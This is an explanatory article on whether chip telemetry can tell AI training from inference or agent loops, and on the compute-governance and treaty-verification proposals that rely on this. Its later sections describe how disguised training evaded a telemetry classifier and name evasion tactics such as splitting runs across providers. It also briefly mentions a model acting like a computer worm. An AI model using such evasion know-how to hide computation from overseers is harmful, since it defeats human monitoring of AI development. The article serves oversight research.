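# Can hardware signals show what kind of AI workload a chip is running?

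## What a chip does when it trains a model, answers a request or runs an agent

Workload classification means inferring what kind of computation a chip is running from signals that do not show the computation's content. The chips here are accelerators, processors such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs that do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Most of the signals are telemetry, which means readings of a machine's physical or operating state, such as power draw, temperature, memory in use and data transferred. Data-centre operators already collect many of these readings to keep their machines running. AI governance researchers want to know whether they could use the same readings to tell if a chip is training an AI model, running a finished one, or doing something unrelated, such as a weather simulation.

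Part of the interest in hardware signals comes from a gap in rules that count training compute. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. Such a threshold measures how much arithmetic went into making a model, not what people do with it afterwards. The same model can translate one document and stop, or it can drive software that plans, runs commands and keeps going for days. Telling these uses apart requires some other evidence, and one candidate is the hardware on which the model runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether workloads can be reliably classified as "either training, inference, or non-AI-related". It does not ask whether an agent can be distinguished from a service, which is harder because of what the chip does in each case.

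### One training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training is computation that changes the weights step by step.

Each training step begins with a forward pass. The chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers, using matrix multiplications, to predict each next token. It then compares the predictions with the real text to compute the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. The chip keeps many of the intermediate results, called activations, because it will need them again shortly.

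The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient, which shows, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally, in the optimizer update, a rule such as Adam combines the new gradient with running averages from earlier steps and writes new weight values. This update is what makes the process training, since forward and backward passes alone leave the model unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study of how performance grows with size, data and compute, defines a training step as one such update. By default, its runs made 250,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

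This bookkeeping makes training a model take far more memory than running it. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of a model with 13 billion parameters. Training it might take 40 gigabytes for the parameters, 100 gigabytes for the optimizer's running averages and around 2.5 terabytes for activations, spread over many chips. Running it takes 26 gigabytes for one copy of the weights, with no gradients or optimizer state and negligible activations.

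### One inference request

Inference means running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs. Its two phases load the chip so differently that the textbook describes them as separate tasks.

Prefill processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can run them through the model in parallel, much as it does in the forward pass of training. For every token in every layer, it computes two sets of numbers, called a key and a value, and saves them in the KV cache because they are needed to process later tokens. Decode then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so each needs its own pass through the model. Each pass reads the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens and adds one more entry. Without the cache, the chip would have to reprocess the entire text for every token it generated.

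The price of the cache is memory. For the 13-billion-parameter model, How To Scale Your Model puts the KV cache of a single 8,192-token sequence at 6.7 gigabytes, so four such conversations fill about as much memory as the weights. (Newer models use designs that shrink the cache considerably.)

### Counting the operations

A standard rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4, which brings training to about 6. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 4 from the calculus. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two of the same size, one to get the gradient for the weights and another to carry the error signal to the previous layer. Kaplan and colleagues used these figures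 in 2020, and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) still uses them, counting 2NT operations forward and 4NT backward for N parameters and T tokens. The rule leaves out the optimizer update because it adds so little arithmetic.

For a model with 7 billion parameters the sums are easy:

- Forward pass: 2 × 7 billion = 14 billion operations per token.
- Training: 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion operations per token.
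- A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer: 1,500 × 14 billion = 21 trillion operations.
- Training on a trillion tokens: about 4.2 × 10²² operations.

The rule has some known limits. It leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones and needs more arithmetic as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention overtakes the rest of the arithmetic in training at around 64,000 tokens for a large model, and at shorter lengths for a smaller one. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, the parameter count should include only the weights each token activates. Training systems also often discard activations to save memory and recompute them later, which raises the real figure above 6.

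The total number of operations a chip performs isn't enough to tell training from inference. Training takes three times as many operations per token, but the chip's activity doesn't show how many tokens it processed. Serving 3 trillion tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10²² operations, the same as training it on 1 trillion.

The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic is more informative. Google's TPU v5e, for example, can do about 197 trillion operations a second and read about 820 billion bytes a second from its memory. At two bytes per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 gigabytes, so reading it once takes about 17 milliseconds. Decoding one token for a single user takes only about 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the chip spends nearly all its time reading weights. Prefilling a 1,000-token prompt takes about 71 milliseconds of arithmetic for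 the same 17 milliseconds of reading, so arithmetic is the limit. For these matrix multiplications, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 240 tokens per pass. Training is far above that threshold because its batches are enormous, and so is prefill, except for short prompts. On this measure, prefill has more in common with training than with decode, so inference doesn't have a single signature.

### Many requests on one chip

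Decoding for one user leaves the arithmetic units almost idle, so operators serve many users together. If a server runs a fixed batch of requests to completion, the short answers wait for the longest one. Continuous batching avoids this by updating the batch after every iteration (one pass through the model), removing finished requests and adding waiting ones. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) credits the method to a 2022 system called Orca, and *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) describes it as the standard in all modern serving systems. Prefill and decode can also share an iteration. *CoRun* (2026) explains that some servers cut a long prompt into chunks and run each chunk alongside other users' decoding, so what the GPU executes at any moment depends on which requests are in the batch. A reading from such a chip therefore reflects the combined work of those requests.

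With prefix caching, a server that receives a request beginning with the same text as an earlier one can reuse the keys and values for that text and prefill only the rest. For example, prefilling a 20,000-token prompt on the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 280 trillion operations, not counting attention. If the first 19,000 tokens match an earlier request, it takes about 14 trillion. The server has to store the old caches, often in the host computer's ordinary memory, and fetch them when the conversation resumes. Such savings are common, at least for agents. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 80.6% of requests in traces from real agent applications reused at least 90% of their prompt.

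### Agent loops and bounded services

In an agent loop, the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes into the next model call. The most familiar version is ReAct, a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAct as the basis of coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

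Say a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model receives the request along with a list of tools it may use. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call, perhaps an instruction to run the test. Ordinary software runs the test, adds the output to the end of the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which now asks to open a file, and so on. The loop ends when the model replies with a final answer and no tool call. Zou and colleagues put the growth of the conversation into a formula, which in plain notation reads:

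context(next) = context(now) + model's reply + tool output + any new instruction from the user

Here "+" means joining texts end to end. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the software has to send the whole context every time. Each prompt therefore begins with the previous one, which makes prefix caching well suited to agents.

When an agent uses a model, the accelerator runs only prefill and decode, as it does for any other user. The agent's loop is in the software that determines whether to send another request, and that software may be on a different machine, owned by a different company. Any sign of an agent on the chip therefore has to come from the pattern of its requests, such as the time between them and the increasingly long opening text that successive requests share.

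The idea of a bounded service comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed thinking about advanced AI in terms of services rather than as a single mind with its own goals. He defines services as tasks performed to serve a client, and says they typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation system, for example, finishes its job when it has translated the text, however much it knows about the world. The entry on AI services at LessWrong, an online forum, contrasts bounded services with agentic systems that carry out open-ended goals over unbounded time.

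Despite that contrast, an agent can provide a service, and Drexler himself treats agents as one class of product that does. "Agent loop" describes who picks the next action, while "bounded service" describes whether the work has limits. Four cases show that either can occur without the other.

Translating a contract that someone pastes in is a bounded service with no loop, in which the chip does only one prefill and one run of decoding.

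Suppose a company lets a coding agent make up to 30 model calls to repair a failing test, and software shuts the agent off at that limit. The model picks every action, so this is an agent loop. It is also a bounded service, because it has a defined task and a limit on calls.

If the same agent has no limit and is told to keep improving the company's product indefinitely, it runs in an unbounded agent loop.

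Finally, an analyst drafts a report with a model's help, reading each reply before deciding what to ask for next. This may take twenty calls with a steadily growing context, but it is not an agent loop, because a person chooses each step and decides when to stop. On the serving side it can still look a lot like one, since each prompt begins with the previous one whether a tool or a person supplied the new text. The distinction is even less clear in real products, where users approve actions or step in halfway. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) sorted the steps of coding agents into user-initiated and tool-initiated ones. It counted a message that the user typed while the agent was still working under the tool-initiated steps, because the message reached the model together with the next tool result.

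The two coding agents are hard to tell apart because they may run identical computations on identical text up to the thirtieth call. The only difference between them is a limit set in software, and no measurement of those thirty calls could reveal it.

### Three questions, and how to score the answers

Identifying what a chip is doing therefore means answering three questions. Is the chip doing AI work or some other heavy computing? If it is AI work, is it training or inference? If it is inference, do the requests belong to an agent loop or to a bounded service? The first two answers depend on the computation itself, including whether there is a backward pass and whether anything writes new weights. The third depends on how requests follow one another, who chose them and what limits apply. A method that answers one question may not answer the next. For example, a classifier that separated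 training from inference perfectly would still give all four cases above the same label.

Researchers score classifiers with several standard measures. For a classifier that flags training jobs, accuracy is the share of all jobs that it classifies correctly. Recall is the share of training jobs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged jobs that are training. The false-positive rate is the share of non-training jobs that it flags.

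These can differ greatly. One example is a classifier with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, tested on 10,000 jobs, first with equal numbers of training and inference jobs, as in a laboratory test, and then with only 100 training jobs among the 10,000.

| Measure | 5,000 training jobs in 10,000 | 100 training jobs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
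| Accuracy | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 97.9% | 32.4% |

In the second column, the classifier correctly flags 95 training jobs and wrongly flags 198 others, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms, even though accuracy has gone up. A classifier that labelled every job as inference would be even more accurate, at 99%, but would miss every training job. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of jobs used to measure it.

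It also matters which jobs the researchers tested. A held-out test uses a model, chip or disguise that was not used to build the classifier. A classifier can do very well on familiar workloads but badly on held-out ones. Testing disguised jobs is especially important because some customers will have a reason to hide what they are running. Reuel and colleagues mention that customers could add noise to the way a job uses the hardware, or split the job across several accounts, cloud providers or clusters.

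## Governance proposals that depend on knowing what chips run

The accuracy a workload classifier needs depends on who uses its output and for what. A cloud company may only want to know which customers to question about their work. A state checking a rival's compliance with a treaty needs evidence that remains reliable even when the rival owns the chips and has had years to prepare a deception. Researchers have written proposals for both situations, and most concern the training of very large models.

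These governance proposals start with chips because chips are easier to track than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and people can count the operations. By contrast, a finished model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it.

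### Cloud companies as observers

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies act as intermediaries for regulators, as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They would check who their customers are, keep records of what they use, and tell the government when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. To do this, they would have to sort large workloads into four stages of a model's life: design, when researchers experiment with architectures and datasets; training on a large dataset; enhancement, such as fine-tuning on a smaller dataset; and deployment, when people use the finished model.

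The cloud company already has most of the evidence. Its bills record how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify those records. Its maintenance systems record power draw and traffic between machines. Some companies also collect readings from individual chips, such as how busy the cores and memory are, though this is harder when a customer rents a bare machine and controls all its software. Cloud companies don't normally look at customers' code or data, and Heim and colleagues don't want them to.

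Bills alone settle a lot, because they put a ceiling on what a customer could have done:

most operations possible = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

A customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, so the cloud provider can rule out a reportable run on that rental without any classifier. Heim and colleagues estimate that crossing the threshold takes tens of thousands of NVIDIA H100 chips running for 90 days, and very few customers rent on that scale. Filtering by size also makes false alarms less of a problem, because large training runs are fairly common among the few customers who remain.

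For the customers who remain, Heim and colleagues outline a procedure in which the company gathers labelled examples of jobs on its largest hardware configurations and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers declare what they intend to run. The company checks each declaration against the classifier's output and investigates further where its result is uncertain. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to appear as tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and communicating little with the internet.

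Heim and colleagues identify several weaknesses. Published classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy, mostly on jobs run by the researchers who built them, and even a 5% error rate may be too high when false alarms go to a regulator. A customer can split a training run among several cloud companies, as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Some leading developers also own their data centres or have close financial ties to a cloud company, which then has a reason to help them hide what they run. Changes to the weights in a chip's memory would be the most direct evidence of training. They would be hard to disguise because efficient training requires them, but the paper lists observing them as not currently possible.

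### Chips that keep their own records

Other researchers propose that the chip keep the records, so that a government doesn't have to rely on the cloud company. They call this a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into or attached to a chip that helps verify or enforce rules on its use. Aarne, Fist and Withers discuss several such mechanisms in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), as do Kulp and colleagues in a RAND report of the same year. O'Gara and colleagues (2025) describe similar mechanisms for reporting how much compute a training run used and its cluster's configuration or location.

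The simplest mechanism is a meter. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. Ansari reports that Kulp and colleagues suggest adapting these counters and adding logic that holds the chip to a maximum set by a licence. In a related scheme, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The extra circuitry could be small. Ansari cites a separate design by Petrie in which 10,000 licensing blocks, each of up to 40,000 transistors, would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

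A meter shows the licensing authority how many operations a chip has performed but not what they were for, so a cap would stop training runs and popular chatbots alike. Regulators could give inference companies larger allowances, but they would then need another way to check that those companies were doing inference.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally take a snapshot of the model weights in memory and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a sample of chips. The owner would have to produce a record of a permitted training run that led to exactly those weights, and the inspectors could test the record by re-running parts of the training on a cluster that both sides trust. Governments would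 also have to track chip sales, since inspectors can't check chips they don't know exist.

A large training run uses many chips, so inspectors could detect a hidden one by checking a small random sample. If a tenth of a company's chips had worked on a hidden run, and each had logged a snapshot, a random sample of 50 chips would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

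Interpreting a snapshot is the hard part. In principle, a model's weights produce the same hash week after week if the model is only serving users, but not if it is in training. But the firmware has to find the weights among everything else in memory, and the chip may be running a simulation with no weights at all. Shavit acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to tell neural-network training from the jobs the rules would exempt. The method of proving a training record is also unfinished. Ansari reports that current versions rely on rules of thumb and have no proof of security.

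Petrie and colleagues (2025) described a more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets if someone tries to break in. The guarantee processor monitors every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. It could then produce signed statements for a regulator or a group of governments about the amount of compute used, the training data, or the conditions under which a model is deployed. By accounting for all the chip's work, it could also support negative claims, such as that the chip did not perform a forbidden operation.

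FlexHEG would be far better able than a power meter to distinguish training from inference, because it has access to the chip's instructions. It would still need rules for interpreting those instructions, and its designers expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. There is no published estimate of how much routing all of the chip's traffic through another processor would slow it down.

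### Checking a declaration

In much of the work on treaties, the inspected country declares what its chips are doing and inspectors check whether the evidence fits, so no classifier has to identify an unknown job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses are as described and checking that there are no undeclared ones. It covers only projects using thousands of chips for months, and proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in theory be sufficient on its own if fully developed.

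One layer is security features in the chips, which log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Another is network taps, devices on the cables between chips that copy the traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the declared workload. A further layer uses analog sensors, such as power meters, to indicate how much computing the data centre did in total. Trusted machines re-run samples of the declared work, and inspectors use both sources to check whether that work accounts for all the computing. The remaining layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

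Here the other parties to the agreement, or an inspectorate they trust, would receive the results and would need to tell declared computing from undeclared computing. A power meter that can't recognise training could still help show that some computing is missing from the declaration. However, the inspected country has to disclose much more, and both sides need equipment that neither can tamper with.

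*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes verification based on chip-hours. Inspectors would account for as many chip-hours as they can, then check whether enough remain for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, 360,000 remain unverified. At a sustained 400 trillion operations a second per chip, those hours would allow about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly one two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Twenty such centres working together could reach the threshold in ten months using only their unverified chip-hours.

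In distributed training, distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging relatively little data. Ansari cites start-ups that have used such methods across continents to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could arrange their hardware to stay outside registration and monitoring rules. He recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, protecting whistleblowing, and setting thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. These measures don't depend on recognising training from its telemetry.

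Scher and Thiergart think that classifying chips' workloads from non-invasive readings such as power is "likely difficult" when the opponent is a well-resourced state, though temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labeled examples. They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can leave a group of chips, so that the group can answer text requests but can't contribute efficiently to a large training run. With that limit in place, a classifier would have less to infer.

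### What is ready

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Several have two ratings, because a basic version exists while a stronger one doesn't. The table uses the ratings from the body of the paper.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud metadata and billing records; workload classification with cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of chip trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud access; export controls; compute licensing based on reports; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
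| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; power monitoring that picks out AI; identity checks on cloud customers; location tracking by software; chip registries; remote attestation using commercial security features; external limits on cluster networking; broader controls on chip production |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering; attestation of workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG claims; attestation and location tracking that resist tampering; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
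| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; networking limits built into chips; remote disablement as a political matter |

The paper's summary table rates power monitoring slightly more favorably than the text does. The table lists it as deployable now without qualification, while the text limits that rating to coarse detection and notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power.

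Ansari supports the top rating for workload classification with the 95% result, which he describes as accuracy in "identifying AI training". His source, Heim and colleagues, describes it as accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Telling one architecture from another is a different task from telling training from inference. The technology is ready in the sense that a cloud company could run such a classifier today, but the result doesn't show that the company could safely act on its output.

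Mechanisms for the most demanding uses are mostly far off. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. He worries this may be too slow. Requirements on new chips are practical partly because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, but that may change.

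There is also disagreement about how secure the mechanisms have to be. A company that wants to avoid a reporting rule will probably attack software before it opens up chips, so signed firmware and secure start-up may be enough to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state can afford a laboratory that alters a chip's circuits, but altering thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari concludes that hardware doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. His argument is weaker against a state that secretly changes the design before manufacture, because every chip would then have the flaw.

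### Laws and products so far

Compute rules have depended mainly on what companies report. Under Executive Order 14110, developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 12 days to reach the training threshold. The order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Applying either training threshold requires first separating training from other workloads. According to Ansari, neither the US nor the EU set up an independent technical means of checking the reported figures.

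Recent US interest in chip security has focused on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area further. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

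A location check shows where a chip is, which may reveal that someone has diverted it to a country under export controls. It doesn't show what the chip is running, because the chip would give the same reply whether it was training a model or using one to translate a contract.

NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, announced in December 2025, collects more relevant readings, including power draw, utilization and memory bandwidth, which a workload classifier could use. But customers choose whether to install the software, and it is meant to help them run their machines efficiently. Before regulators could use it, they would need rules on who receives the readings, a way to stop customers from falsifying them, and a tested method for classifying workloads from them.

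### Restricting training while allowing inference

Most of these proposals aim to control training and leave inference alone. Shavit's scheme excludes the policing of deployed models, and the networking limits that Scher and Thiergart favour are meant to hinder training while permitting inference. The reasoning is that dangerous abilities arise in training, which only a few organisations do at the largest scale, while millions of people use inference for ordinary purposes. A rule that spares inference is also easier for a country to accept.

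The approach works only if training and inference differ enough in their hardware signatures for an inspector to tell them apart, and enough in risk for the distinction to be useful. Ansari doubts that either difference will last. The computations may become more alike as systems change, and a model can often solve harder problems when given more computing time to answer, with no change to its weights. He also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers could stay below a training threshold by adapting an existing model or using a larger model to teach a smaller one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so a detector built to find huge runs could easily miss it.

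Some proposals cover deployment. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers may release a powerful model widely only after testing it. FlexHEG could in principle report on how a model is deployed. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount of inference compute indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast, which could matter if the model is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring inference critical to many policy goals, but say inspectors would need to know about every deployed copy. They suggest keeping the model's weights inside one closely watched data centre. Even so, Ansari finds almost no mechanisms for governing inference in the literature.

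### Where agents fit

None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy is designed to distinguish an agent loop from other inference. Heim and colleagues' four workload categories don't separate the two either, because both count as deployment.

Heim and colleagues suggest that future rules for deployed systems could consider a system's access to the outside world and its ability to act with little supervision when deciding whether to regulate it. They don't propose a chip reading that would measure either. They also consider a model that behaves like a computer worm, and conclude that a cloud company can't currently cut off a model for dangerous behaviour without looking at the customer's code or data.

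Inspectors could also check declarations if developers had to declare the software around a model as well as the model. They could read the code and check it for a loop and for any limit on the number of calls. They would then have to confirm that the developer was running this code, even though the loop may run on an ordinary server outside the monitored cluster. The chips' telemetry would help confirm the amount of computing, but the evidence that the system was an agent would come from the code.

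## Classifying workloads from the chip's own counters

NVIDIA's chips contain sensors and counters that track heat, power and activity. Software on the host computer can read them through NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, without measurably affecting the running job. The readings contain none of the customer's text, code or weights. If they were enough to recognise training, a cloud company could start checking for it with the chips it already has.

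### The first classifiers

Researchers first studied workload classification for reasons unrelated to governance. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to help data-centre operators match jobs to suitable hardware. They published readings from 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster and challenged other researchers to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was running. Each recording lasted about 60 seconds and came from seven GPU sensors covering utilization, memory, temperature and power.

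In their own best attempt, Tang and colleagues reduced each recording to 28 numbers measuring how much each sensor's readings varied and how each pair of sensors varied together. They then used a random forest to predict the network from those numbers. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power draw varies by more than a certain amount. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the examples, and the forest combines their answers. Tang and colleagues' forest identified the right network for 93.0% of recordings from the middle of a job but only 81.8% of those from the first minute. The researchers suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data.

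Seven simple sensors therefore provide a good deal of detail about a workload. But every labelled job was a training job, so the result doesn't show that telemetry can distinguish training from inference.

### How a training detector works

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the distinction that matters to regulators, which is whether a GPU is training a model. (They cite Tang and colleagues as evidence that telemetry can separate machine learning from other computing, but the labelled jobs in that study included no other computing.)

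Their classifier reads nine NVML counters once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, core clock speed, memory clock speed, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link between the chip and its host computer.

To learn what different jobs look like, Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. The recordings add up to about 117 GPU-hours:

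| Kind of job | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 | Image classifiers, small language models, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs, LoRA |
| Training, disguised | 421 | Twenty families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image classification, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

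LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of training that updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds, and computed 166 features for each window. Most are ordinary statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the mean, the spread and the highest value. Others measure repetition, which is useful because training performs the same step over and over. Autocorrelation, for example, compares a signal with the same signal a few seconds earlier, so it is high when a pattern repeats at that interval. A few more measure how quickly memory fills up or how much of the time the chip is idle.

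A random forest of 400 trees uses these features to estimate the probability that the window shows training. Rahman and Tajdari also tried simpler methods, including logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. It was about 8 percentage points less accurate than the forest, which suggests that much of the evidence is in combinations of readings, such as how power varies while memory use is growing.

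The version they recommend for real use has two stages. The first forest uses every feature to classify the job as AI or not. If it is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference, using only ratios and patterns over time. The second forest leaves out absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed because these depend heavily on the particular chip and model, and a classifier that relied on them might fail on new ones.

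### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar jobs

In the main test, Rahman and Tajdari split the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested every group. Accuracy was 98.2%, with a recall of 98.9%, a false-positive rate of 3.06% and a precision of 97.4%. Other tests held out more than the individual run:

| What the classifier had not seen | Result |
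|---|---|
| The run | 98.2% accuracy |
| The workload (undisguised jobs only) | 97.6% accuracy on average |
| The GPU model | 100% accuracy on eight models, slightly less on the ninth |
| The disguise, when attackers did not know the classifier | 95.2% accuracy on average |
| The disguise, including attackers who knew an earlier version | 92.2% accuracy on average |
| The disguise, when training used several GPUs | At least 99.6% detected |
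| The disguise, in the hardest family | 43% detected |

The 98.2% figure mostly reflects new runs of programs that were also in the training data. Each distinct workload had about nine runs, and the train-test split kept the windows of a run together but could put different runs of the same program on both sides. For an ordinary workload that was not in the training data, the better guide is 97.6%, which comes from an early version of the classifier trained only on undisguised jobs.

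The classifier seems to transfer very well to new chips. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each of the nine, and it made no errors on eight of them. The exception was the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in its text and 99.8% in a table. These scores are better than those on the main test, although an unfamiliar chip should be harder to classify. This is probably because the main test included disguised jobs, while the chips in the training data had already run many of the same programs as the held-out chip. Training on a single GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but it often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting examples from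 a variety of chips.

All nine GPU models are NVIDIA products released since 2020, so the result doesn't cover Google's TPUs or chips from AMD and Huawei. No run used more than eight GPUs in one machine, and the average run lasted under three minutes, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some of the features describe memory activity in the first 30 seconds of a job, which an inspector who arrived partway through a run would miss.

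### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs did badly and missed one disguise completely. After retraining on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A regulator mainly needs to know how well the classifier does on disguises it hasn't seen, so they left each of the 20 families out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on the missing family.

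The average accuracy was 95.2% for the 18 families whose designers had no knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% after adding two families whose designers had access to an earlier version. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) gives 98.2% as the average over held-out disguises, but in the original paper that is the headline accuracy across the whole collection of jobs.

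The averages also overstate how well the classifier would catch a deliberate evader, because they count every family equally, while someone hiding a training run would try to pick whichever works best. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%, and the lowest was 42.6%, for a family designed by attackers who knew the earlier classifier. Keeping the classifier secret would therefore help, but an evader could still build a similar one from published methods and practise against it.

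Disguised training was much easier to catch on several GPUs, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% in all four families. This is encouraging because frontier models are trained on many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result to the classifier learning to recognise exchanges of data over NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA chips. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected its indirect effects, perhaps on power draw or utilization. The result also may not hold beyond eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication, but they didn't test one.

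### Does training have to use more energy?

Rahman and Tajdari offer a physical reason to think that training is hard to hide. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so it should also take about three times the energy. They argue that evaders can spread out that energy use over time but can't avoid it unless they stop updating the weights.

This is right about energy per token, but energy has the same drawback as a count of operations: the monitor can't divide it by the number of tokens. Its power reading is energy per second. Take the 7-billion-parameter model from earlier, and suppose that a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and draws 600 watts while doing so, whether it is training or running prefill:

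| | Training | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 42 billion | 14 billion |
| Tokens per second | About 9,500 | About 28,600 |
| Energy per token | 0.063 joules | 0.021 joules |
| Power reading | 600 watts | 600 watts |
| Energy in 30 seconds | 18,000 joules | 18,000 joules |

The energy per token differs by a factor of three, but the meter gives the same reading in both columns because the chip running prefill processed three times as many tokens in the same time. Adding up the energy over a 30-second window doesn't help, because the total is just the average power multiplied by the window's length.

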